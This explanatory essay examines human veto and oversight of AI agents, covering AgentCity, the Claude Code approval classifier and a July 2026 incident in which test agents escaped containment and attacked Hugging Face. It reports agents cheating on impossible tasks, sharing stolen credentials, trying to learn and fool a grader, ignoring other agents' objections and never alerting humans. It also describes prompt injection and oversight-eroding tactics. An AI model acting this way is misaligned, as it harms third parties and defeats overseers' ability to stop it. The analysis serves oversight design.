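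Penalties also have a time limit, though it isn't listed as a deadline. The system returns an agent's deposit once the task passes verification. If a hidden fault comes to light a week later, the panel can still ban the agent but can no longer take the deposit. The penalty is therefore strongest against harm that shows up quickly, which the automatic checks are also most likely to stop.

### An experiment that counts in rounds

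Ruan and Zhang registered 25 hypotheses in advance, along with the results that would refute them. The main experiment puts 200 agents in a shared economy for 200 rounds, with 250 tasks to complete. Ruan and Zhang designed 60% of the agents to be cooperative, 25% to be self-interested and 15% to be adversarial. The experiment runs each of four configurations ten times. The first has no rules, the second gives the agents rules in their prompts, the third enforces rules through smart contracts, and the fourth adds deposits, rewards and simulated human adjudicators. A second experiment compares the first and fourth configurations in populations of 50 to 1,000 agents.

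The main experiment includes a shock at its halfway point, when 15 more adversarial agents arrive, five of which vote as a bloc, 20 agents with high reputations disappear, and a completed set of tasks fails its audit. One hypothesis is that the Override Panel will act within two legislative rounds of an alert about the bloc. A delay of more than four rounds would count against the design.

The paper describes both experiments as in progress and reports no results from either. It mentions only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which confirmed that the experiment was feasible.

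Even a complete success would reveal little about whether people can respond in time. The experiment's adjudicators are a program with fixed decision rules, which Ruan and Zhang concede makes them more consistent than real ones. The bigger problem for a veto is that the experiment measures the panel's speed in simulation steps, called rounds. Two legislative rounds could be 40 simulation rounds, since the legislature normally meets once every 20. Neither number can be compared with the night's sleep or the 12.5-hour audit that would delay a real panel.

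The experiment also treats delay only as a drawback. It measures the share of rounds in which governance holds up the work. The hypothesis is that this share will fall from over 8% in the first 20 rounds to under 3% in the last, and it fails if the share stays flat. A falling share might mean that the agents have learned to propose better work, but it might also mean that the checks have stopped catching anything, so interpreting it requires the number of harmful acts that got through. A direct test of delay would keep the institutions the same and change only the length of the wait, whereas the four configurations differ in which institutions exist.

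### Two designs that put the check first

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from March, puts adjudication at a more useful point in the sequence. Ruan uses "Logic Monopoly" for a system in which an agent plans its own work, carries it out and judges the result. His remedy is again three branches, but here the adjudicators check the output before the system releases any result or takes any irreversible action. Unusual cases go to a "Judicial DAO", a court organised and run by blockchain rules.

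Taken literally, this solves the race between the act and the veto, because the act can't start until the check is over, whether that takes a second or a week. But every irreversible act then has to wait for the slowest adjudicator it needs, so the backlog described in the previous section returns in full. Someone also has to decide, before the wait begins, which acts are irreversible. The paper's main example, the settlement of securities trades between countries, is a design exercise, not a trial.

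*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book-length preprint by an engineer at IBM, applies a similar rule inside a single company. One layer of the system proposes an act, a second decides whether to allow it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies the authorisation before the system acts. Goujon also requires autonomous acts to be reversible. This removes much of the need for a waiting period, since mistakes that can be undone later need less scrutiny beforehand. The requirement does not settle how to handle acts that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

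Goujon's book sets a design target for agents of equal rank to reach agreement within 500 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but it contains no measurements of his own. Even if a real system met the target, 500 milliseconds would be a poor deadline for objections, because one agreement in 20 could take longer and the target sets no upper limit for those. The warning from Dwork and colleagues about guessed limits applies here.

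### Can faster deliberation replace the wait?

These designs appeal largely because agents that think in milliseconds should be able to check one another just as fast. This works for some faults. Ruan and Zhang list eight ways a corrupt agent could tamper with a contract while writing it. Automatic checks catch four of them with certainty, including missing access controls and forbidden instructions, and waiting for a human would add nothing there. The other four get through because finding them requires understanding what the code does. The worst is a hidden branch that behaves normally until it receives a particular input. It passes both automatic checks, and Ruan and Zhang guess that a trained human adjudicator would find it 30% to 50% of the time. As in the worked model, making the automatic checks faster wouldn't help.

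One could instead use the time saved to run more checkers. If three checkers each independently notice half of all faults, the chance that at least one notices a given fault is 87.5%. But if all three run on the same language model and make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 50%. Ruan and Zhang recognise this and want the checkers to use models from different companies.

The 87.5% figure also assumes that one objection is enough to block an action. AgentCity requires two of three services to agree on these checks, which suggests that two mistaken checkers could outvote a correct one. If two of the three had to notice a fault, they would catch only 50% of faults, the same as a single checker. Giving each checker a veto would restore the 87.5%, but it would also let any one of them block harmless work by mistake.

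Debate among the checkers may not improve on this. Ruan and Zhang cite *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which found that debate between language models behaves like a martingale unless something pushes it towards better answers. In a martingale, the expected value after the next round equals the current value, so the agents' opinions may change during the debate but on average don't move closer to the truth. This is why AgentCity publishes performance data before discussion starts. If the finding holds generally, a thousand rounds of debate in one second would help little more than one round, and the agents would need new evidence.

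Fast deliberation preserves the first of a delay's five functions, noticing a problem, if the problem is visible in the proposal. It preserves the second, gathering information, only if somebody has already collected that information. Calming down, another function of delay, hardly applies to agents.

The agents could organise opposition more easily than their owners could. In the planned experiment, a fifth of the 200 agents can call a special session of the legislature, and 40 agents could presumably agree to do so within seconds. The owners bear the losses, but only the agents vote in the legislature, and a contract can go from proposal to deployment in under an hour on the default settings. An owner who checks the system once a day would usually find out about a new contract after it was already in force.

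An agent can't withdraw from AgentCity while it is taking part in a job, and its registration deposit stays locked until it withdraws. An owner who dislikes a new rule therefore has to wait for the agent's current work to finish to withdraw it, and the rule may apply in the meantime. To protect that owner, a constitution would need a notice period, measured in days, between the vote and the start of the contract.

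## Human approval of coding agents' actions

AgentCity is still mostly a design, but software developers already use a simpler veto over AI agents every day. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the developer's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's original default, in which the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. The agent proposes a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits until the user answers, however long that takes. The command runs only if the user allows it, and if the user refuses, the agent has to try something else.

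The user has no deadline for vetoing a command, and the command doesn't run if the user never answers, so this check fails only if the user approves a harmful command. Most of the figures on how often that happens come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and used some of them to justify changing it.

### Nearly every request gets a yes

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to that engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more critically. But people also reject plans because they want something else, so the gap doesn't show how many dangers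 they miss.

An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

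The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But they knew the vendor was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Even if developers at work rejected such commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects results like these to decades of research on automation. People who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of a Volvo Cars experiment in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

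Giving users more time would not fix this, because a user with hours to answer a prompt may still answer in two seconds. The T in the race model helps only if the checker spends it looking for harm.

### Having a veto and using it

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to veto, which is people's power to stop the agent, from the propensity to veto, which is how likely they are to use that power. If propensity falls far enough, the veto still exists but no longer restrains anything.

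Clark's main argument is that an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected gains if people overrule it less often. It can achieve this without harming anyone or taking away their power to stop it. Clark acknowledges that people dispute how common such agents are. A long series of prompts was enough to make the testers less likely to overrule the agent.

Many users also give up some of their capacity to approve or reject an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

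People let the agent work unchecked more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.) Anthropic explains that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

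That is plausible, but few of the interruptions look like vetoes of dangerous actions. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

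When users switch from approving a coding agent's actions to interrupting them, silence allows an action instead of blocking it, so a veto must again arrive before the action finishes. A user who interrupts 30 seconds into a turn can't stop a deletion that finished after 10 seconds.

Training could further reduce users' propensity to veto. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired users can train the system to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. It would weaken the veto much as Clark describes, even if the agent had no goal of its own.

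### The deleted branches

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that a coding assistant from Replit wiped a production database, one in live use. Anthropic's incident log describes a smaller case that shows how such a mistake happens. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a system that stores successive versions of software, a branch is a separate line of work, and remote branches are kept on a server that colleagues often share. According to Anthropic, the agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern and deleted them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

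A command like this usually takes seconds, and the people whose work is at risk may know nothing about it. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the user had just asked for a deletion and would have seen a deletion command.

Delaying the deletion would have given the branches' owners a chance to object. The server could hide a branch immediately but keep its contents for 30 days. Suppose the owner notices the loss at a constant rate, as in the race model, and takes a week on average. The chance that the owner hasn't noticed is 87% after one day and 1.4% after 30 days. The agent can keep working during the wait, so the delay requires little more than storage. Git already offers some of this protection, because deleting a branch removes its label before it removes the work, and colleagues may have copies. A team that noticed quickly could often recover the work, although Anthropic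 describes the deletion as irreversible.

This protection disappears if the agent is also allowed to erase the stored copies. Stored copies also can't undo a disclosure. In another incident from the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could cancel the token, but nobody could be sure it hadn't been copied first.

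Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check each one. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions through its public interface appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the review team in the worked model would have to read eight of the 1,000 acts each hour, well within its limit of 30. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see the longer sequences they belonged to.

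### A program in the user's place

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In this mode a program called a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a fast filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower check examines those. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control.

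When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If the agent is running in a mode where it can't ask the user, the program ends the session. The president's ten-day rule has a similar provision for when Congress has adjourned and can't receive a returned bill.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the vendor's study, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it caught, whereas the worked model assumed that people find the harms a machine misses as easily as the rest.

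Human review might add more where an action's danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Attentive users could catch some of these errors because they know what they meant. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

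The classifier also did better in real use, though the comparison is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The same article describes a near miss at Anthropic, in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

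On his software blog, Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts don't keep people safe. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to run a harmless-looking tool that steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded. That would reduce L, the size of the loss, whether or not anyone noticed the attack.

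### What checking costs

Each approval prompt stops the work until somebody answers it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under the old default, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in auto mode the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under that default. Anthropic also found that, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more sets of code changes. The company didn't assign the mode at random, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

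Human oversight can cost more than the agent itself. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and language-model use for only 20 to 25%. These figures describe a common pattern among such agents, not a measurement of a particular one. Oversight's share may be lower for coding agents, whose model costs are significant.

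This cost covers checks on only some of the work. When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If these reviews were the only oversight, and their cost rose in proportion to their number, checking every run would multiply the variable costs by roughly four to eight.

### Reasons before approval, or review afterwards

Mitchell and colleagues want the software to make users think before they approve. They propose pre-commitment, in which users record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. If the user in the branch incident had first written "the old branches on my laptop", a list of branches on the shared server would have looked wrong. At high-stakes moments, the software could also display a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

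These ideas come from research on how people use other automated systems, and the paper doesn't test them on coding agents. It also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Developers who already switch off simple prompts would probably resist writing reasons. Anthropic says the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At a minute each, 100 written reasons would take an hour and 40 minutes, and people could soon start giving the same reason every time.

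Written reasons would leave a record for later audits, but the record could also help shift blame to the user. The Straits Times describes Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. The danger is greatest when the system makes careful review unrealistic but still records the user's approval.

Some of the other measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend would work even when reviewers are tired. An organisation can plant known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did with its dangerous command, and give reviewers who miss them a break or further training. It can also rotate people between tasks and bar them from giving approvals that benefit them.

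Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. It says such rules would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. In practice, much of the checking happens after the work is finished. At Adobe, for example, one team's agent builds and verifies web pages, and engineers then review the proposed changes.

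Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone. But they also recommend batch review, in which the user examines all the changes together after the agent completes a unit of work. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about work that can wait for a reviewer. A proposed change to a web page has no effect until someone accepts it, so reviewing the result is enough to stop a bad one. But if the agent sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file along the way, the review comes too late. Anthropic cautions that its findings may not carry over to fields such as law, medicine and finance, where results are harder to check than software.

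### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act requires that people be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene in, override or reverse what the system does. The summary does not include a requirement that a person approve each action. In Clark's terms, the power to override concerns capacity, and alertness to automation bias concerns propensity.

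Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice and access to education. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an AI agent doesn't necessarily qualify. A coding agent that maintains a shop's website probably wouldn't. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even for agents that do qualify, Gardhouse and colleagues consider the oversight rules a poor fit, because developers intend agents to work largely without people.

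## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the time it took to respond

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

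In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran without the safeguards in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. One of the missing safeguards was an automatic reviewer that examines risky actions before they run, much like the classifier in Claude Code. In preliminary experiments after the attack, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on. Without it, the only check left after the agents escaped the environment meant to contain them was for somebody to notice and stop them.

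### From the first message to the lockout

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an improvised message board on an internal server. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 600 an hour. If each person read 30 items an hour, as in the worked model, about 19 people would have had to read day and night to keep up.

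The attack took many hours, although a single command can run in milliseconds. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agents obtained their first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Passwords and keys from those servers were on the message board 26 minutes later. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

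Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) reports that they took place over four and a half days. That is an average of one every 22 seconds, too fast for anyone to have judged each action. But stopping the attack didn't require that, and a person who noticed the first leak would have had more than 11 hours before the agents ran their first command.

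At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. OpenAI's alert came a week later, so the shutdown was presumably not meant to end the attack, but it slowed the attack more than any check had until then. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

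### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

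The agents then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Investigators found that someone had gained administrator access, so OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

Like a suspensive veto, the interruption delayed the agents for about two days, after which they continued. OpenAI used the time to repair the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. A longer pause would have helped only if it had given them time to work that out.

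Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The on-call staff on 27 June were two weeks early and had the power to stop the run, but they did not recognise the harm. In the race model, they lost through a failure of q, the share of harms a checker can recognise.

### How long each step took

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
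|---|---|---|---|
| First leak to Hugging Face's lockout | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July | About 2 to 3 days |
| First leak to OpenAI's alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to first runs stopped | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert to attribution | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| Attribution to last known copy shut down | 20 July | 29 July | 9 days |
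| Last shutdown to publication of new rules | 29 July | 26 August | 28 days |

Hugging Face must have detected the attack by 13 July, when it locked the agents out, but its public notice does not give the hour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts security alerts detected the attack. The company then used other AI agents to analyse the attack log and says they did in hours what usually takes days. Its first attempt failed because commercial AI services refused to process real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, one anyone can download, on its own machines. A defender that relies on AI for fast checks also has to make sure beforehand that the system will not refuse the task.

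OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on its own systems, not Hugging Face's. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the responders acted, agents solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way.

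The responders began containing the agents before they knew about the connection to Hugging Face. This was sensible, since a person can stop a dangerous program without knowing everything it has done. Identifying the attackers mattered more in the days before the alert. Some agents in the 19 July attack used material that earlier agents had left behind. If OpenAI had known on 16 July that the attackers were its own agents, it might have found that material first.

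OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it made contact again, about Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply led OpenAI to realise it was investigating the same attack. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker only when they shared it.

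OpenAI is the only source for most of the response times after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, confirm that the response was outside their scope. The three of them could not read all the records from even that week. They spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, search the records. They warn that the model made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

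### Why refusal was not a veto

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after it saw that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face. A different agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. Most agents that raised ethical doubts carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing.

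The agent that refused could not slow down the others, because each step of the attack needed only one willing agent, which could then post its discovery for the rest. Suppose 700 agents decide independently and each has a 1% chance of objecting. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one objects, which would stop the attack if a single objection could halt the group. If objectors can only withdraw, about 693 agents continue.

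Real agents would be less reliable than this calculation suggests because their judgements are not independent. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Hamilton wanted more examiners, in more varied situations, to consider each measure. The message board had hundreds of examiners, but nearly all had the same training and many were trying to solve the same problem.

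The agents invented vetoes of their own. One found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto worked because the first agent asked before acting, waited for an answer and chose to obey it.

Other agents gave no real opportunity to object. One announced a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes. Nobody answered, so it went ahead. An agent can read a message and reply in 40 seconds, but only if it is checking the board at the time. Agents also called for a "hold" when they wanted others to leave a shared file or system alone, but some agents ignored these holds. One agent found its files overwritten despite its hold.

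These conventions mostly protected the agents' joint effort to cheat. A binding veto might have stopped the attack if the one agent that refused had used it. But a veto might also have made the attack better organised by preventing agents from spoiling one another's work. A check needs a member whose interests or duties differ from the group's, and the board had none.

By 13 July the agents also had to deal with impersonation, because anyone could post under any name. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures. A signature can prove that an objection came from a particular agent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to respect the objection. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

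No agent alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. None looked for another way to report. With a channel to a human who had the power to stop the run, an agent that objected could have done something more useful than withdraw, but so few agents considered reporting that they might rarely have used it.

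Fear of a later review did not restrain the agents either. They had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that many attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader. The prospect of being caught led the agents to do more damage. Hamilton relied on holding people responsible after they act, which works less well when they think they can hide the evidence.

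The attack shows how little dissent achieves when dissenters have no powers. It doesn't test whether separate agent branches, such as those proposed for AgentCity, would have done better, because all the agents belonged to one developer and none had the job of making rules for the others or judging them.

### New rules and later pauses

The attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. By 16 July, three days after the lockout, the company had arranged for serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

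OpenAI published its new rules on 26 August, though it may have adopted some of them earlier. Its monitors now check the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

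These limits would have led to a pause by about 05:38 on 11 July if the first leak had counted as the first warning. That is 34 minutes after the stolen credentials appeared on the message board and ten and a half hours before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

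The more important change is that the run now pauses by default if doubt remains, whereas in June it continued. But the rule still depends on the judgement of whoever receives the alert. The staff on 27 June correctly identified the source of the suspicious activity and thought it could go on. People who reached the same conclusion today might call the alert a false positive within the 30 minutes and let the run continue.

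On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the experimental model and its derivatives. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told the government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A slow investigation may explain the time between access and discovery in the Medicare case, but the delay after discovery kept the government from checking its own systems.

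On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. If the incident prompted this wider pause, the response took at most five days. By comparison, 14 days passed between the first leak from Hugging Face and the end of training on the model mainly responsible. But the Associated Press tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, which would mean the response took much longer.

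### What a power to stop would add

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act and a Senate bill have raised the question of whether there should be a legal power to stop AI systems. One objection is that such a power does nothing until someone knows to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on 11 July without a new law, because it ran the computers they were working on, but it raised no alert for eight days. A government would have known even less. In the Medicare case, officials who depended on OpenAI for the information could not have ordered a stop until 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access.

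The objection holds for those delays but not for the earlier warnings. On 26 May some OpenAI employees knew that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board. Neither group had a rule requiring them to stop or a reason to pass the decision to someone more cautious. A duty to report incidents quickly to an outside body could help, because that body would have less to lose from interrupting the test. A power to compel a stop would matter most if a developer recognised the danger and refused to act, which did not happen in July.

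Whoever orders a shutdown also needs to know what is running. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the experimental family of models, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or test task.

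## Trading halts after the 2010 flash crash

Stock and futures exchanges have long had automatic stops of the kind OpenAI is now working on. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity as soon as a measured quantity (on an exchange, usually a price) crosses a threshold, so nobody has to notice the danger or decide how to respond. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when people still did most of the trading. By 2010 programs did much of it. On 6 May that year prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, but the fall wasn't deep enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

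### A sale that sped itself up

Two federal agencies investigated the flash crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to their staffs' joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

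The crash started in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the joint report's summary. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts, with people placing some of the orders, had taken the company more than five hours.

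High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts but didn't want to keep them. Their resales added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

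At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

### What a five-second pause can do

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to find out why prices were falling, let alone decide what to do. It worked through its effect on trading programs. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the pause guards against cascades of stop orders, which automatically turn into sales once the price drops to a set level. The exchange pauses trading if such a cascade would move the E-mini price by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time. During the pause, traders and their programs can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then reopens with the same auction that starts each trading day, which sets a single price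 from the waiting orders.

In continuous trading, each sale uses up the best remaining offer to buy, so the price can drop with every trade when offers are scarce. The pause gave buyers' programs time to send new orders before the next sale went through. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says that the pause let traders supply badly needed orders and that this led to the rally.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause at 2:45 and the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes after it, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers had returned.

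This is one event with no comparison, and prices might have recovered without the pause. CME Group also has an interest in praising its own safeguard. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well, and warned that five seconds might be too short if there were important news. Buyers who stay away because of a war or a bank failure need time to learn what happened and work out what it means for their investments.

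Kirilenko and colleagues also looked for a change in how the fastest traders behaved. They examined E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May and picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The relationship between price changes and these accounts' holdings did not change significantly as prices fell, although slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. The 16 accounts' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The data cover only completed trades, so the researchers couldn't see any orders that the fast traders withdrew.

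A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour by individual agents, as AgentCity's automatic freeze does, could have missed the problem if the fastest programs were behaving as usual. The exchange's trigger caught it because a price reflects the combined actions of all traders.

### Pauses that drained the market

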